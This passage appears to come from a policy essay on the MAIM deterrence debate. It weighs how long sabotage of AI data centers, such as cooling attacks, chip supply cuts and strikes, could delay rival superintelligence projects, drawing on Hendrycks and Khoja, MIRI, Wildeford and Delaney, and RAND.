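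Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), both at the Center for AI Safety, argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that AI projects are easy to disrupt because their data centers are too large and too hot to hide underground. They add that powerful states could also block the supply of the best AI chips for months or years. According to them, most projections suggest that a recursion, in which AI develops better AI, would take months to years to produce superintelligence, leaving rivals time to act.

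Their critics doubt that sabotage would cause enough delay. MIRI, a research institute that favours stopping the development of superintelligence, points out in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that developers can return to the last version they saved before the sabotage. A state that expects to dominate the world, or fears that its rival will, is unlikely to give up because of a delay. MIRI adds that even Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached.

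The calculation above supports MIRI's view of short outages. Wildeford and Delaney estimate in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that China is about six months behind the United States. An attack that stopped a training run for 35 hours would delay it by less than 1% of that gap. A five-month delay would nearly close the gap if China kept working at full speed. To matter in a race this close, an attack would therefore have to destroy equipment, cut off the supply of chips or succeed many times.

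Repeated attacks would delay a training run only gradually. If a saboteur caused a 35-hour outage every week, a 90-day run would take about 114 days. The saboteur would have to succeed about 16 times at a site whose staff had good reason to expect more attacks. In tabletop exercises that MIRI describes, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed both sides but stopped neither.

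Each hour of an outage would set research back further during a recursion. If AIs could do a year's worth of research in a month, a 35-hour outage would lose the equivalent of about 18 days of research at the old speed. But a fleet of AI researchers would also be harder to stop than a training run. The AIs don't all have to work in step, so they can run at several sites, and losing one of five equal sites would remove only a fifth of the fleet.

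Wildeford and Delaney also argue that a developer could rebuild a destroyed data center or move its training elsewhere. The Gulf strikes give some support to both sides. Amazon's two regions were still disrupted after more than eight months, which is long enough to matter in an AI race. Yet most customers in Bahrain had moved their work to other regions before a second zone failed. Moving would be much harder for a developer that needed 100,000 GPUs in one place, unless it already had a second cluster that it could reassign from less important work.

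Wildeford and Delaney also objected that people regarded missile attacks on data centers as "beyond the pale", but Iran has since attacked data centers with drones, which weakens that objection. Iran did so during a war, however, and the fear of starting one could still deter a state. Wildeford and Delaney note that in 2018 the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons.

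Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can be useful even if it doesn't stop a project. A rival that expected sabotage would have to spend heavily on protection, leaving less for research. If the threats applied mainly to the riskiest methods, such as a recursion, they might push developers towards safer ones. They also quote an objection from Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the think tank RAND, who say that a state that halts its own project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it might as well continue and hope the attack fails. The reply answers this objection better if the state can continue in a safer way than if it can only stop.

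Covert attacks on cooling would also make poor warnings. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM doesn't depend on knowing who carried out an attack, which is true if the aim is only to cause delay. But they also want early attacks to show a rival that it has crossed a line, and a rival that mistakes sabotage for a broken chiller won't know it has been warned. At a site like CoreWeave's, which had four cooling failures in five weeks, a fifth caused by sabotage would look like another accident. During a crisis, a government might make the opposite mistake and retaliate for an accident.

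The two sides also disagree about whether to protect AI projects. Under MAIM, states should not harden their projects in ways that a rival could see as a drastic escalation, because deterrence works only while the projects remain vulnerable. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), a RAND proposal, instead recommends deterring conflict by making the AI industry more resilient. Developers have good reasons to take the cheaper precautions anyway, since a distant copy of the checkpoints or a pump that staff can run by hand also protects against accidents. As they take these precautions, minor sabotage will cause even shorter delays, and a state that wants to stop a rival will have to threaten something closer to war.
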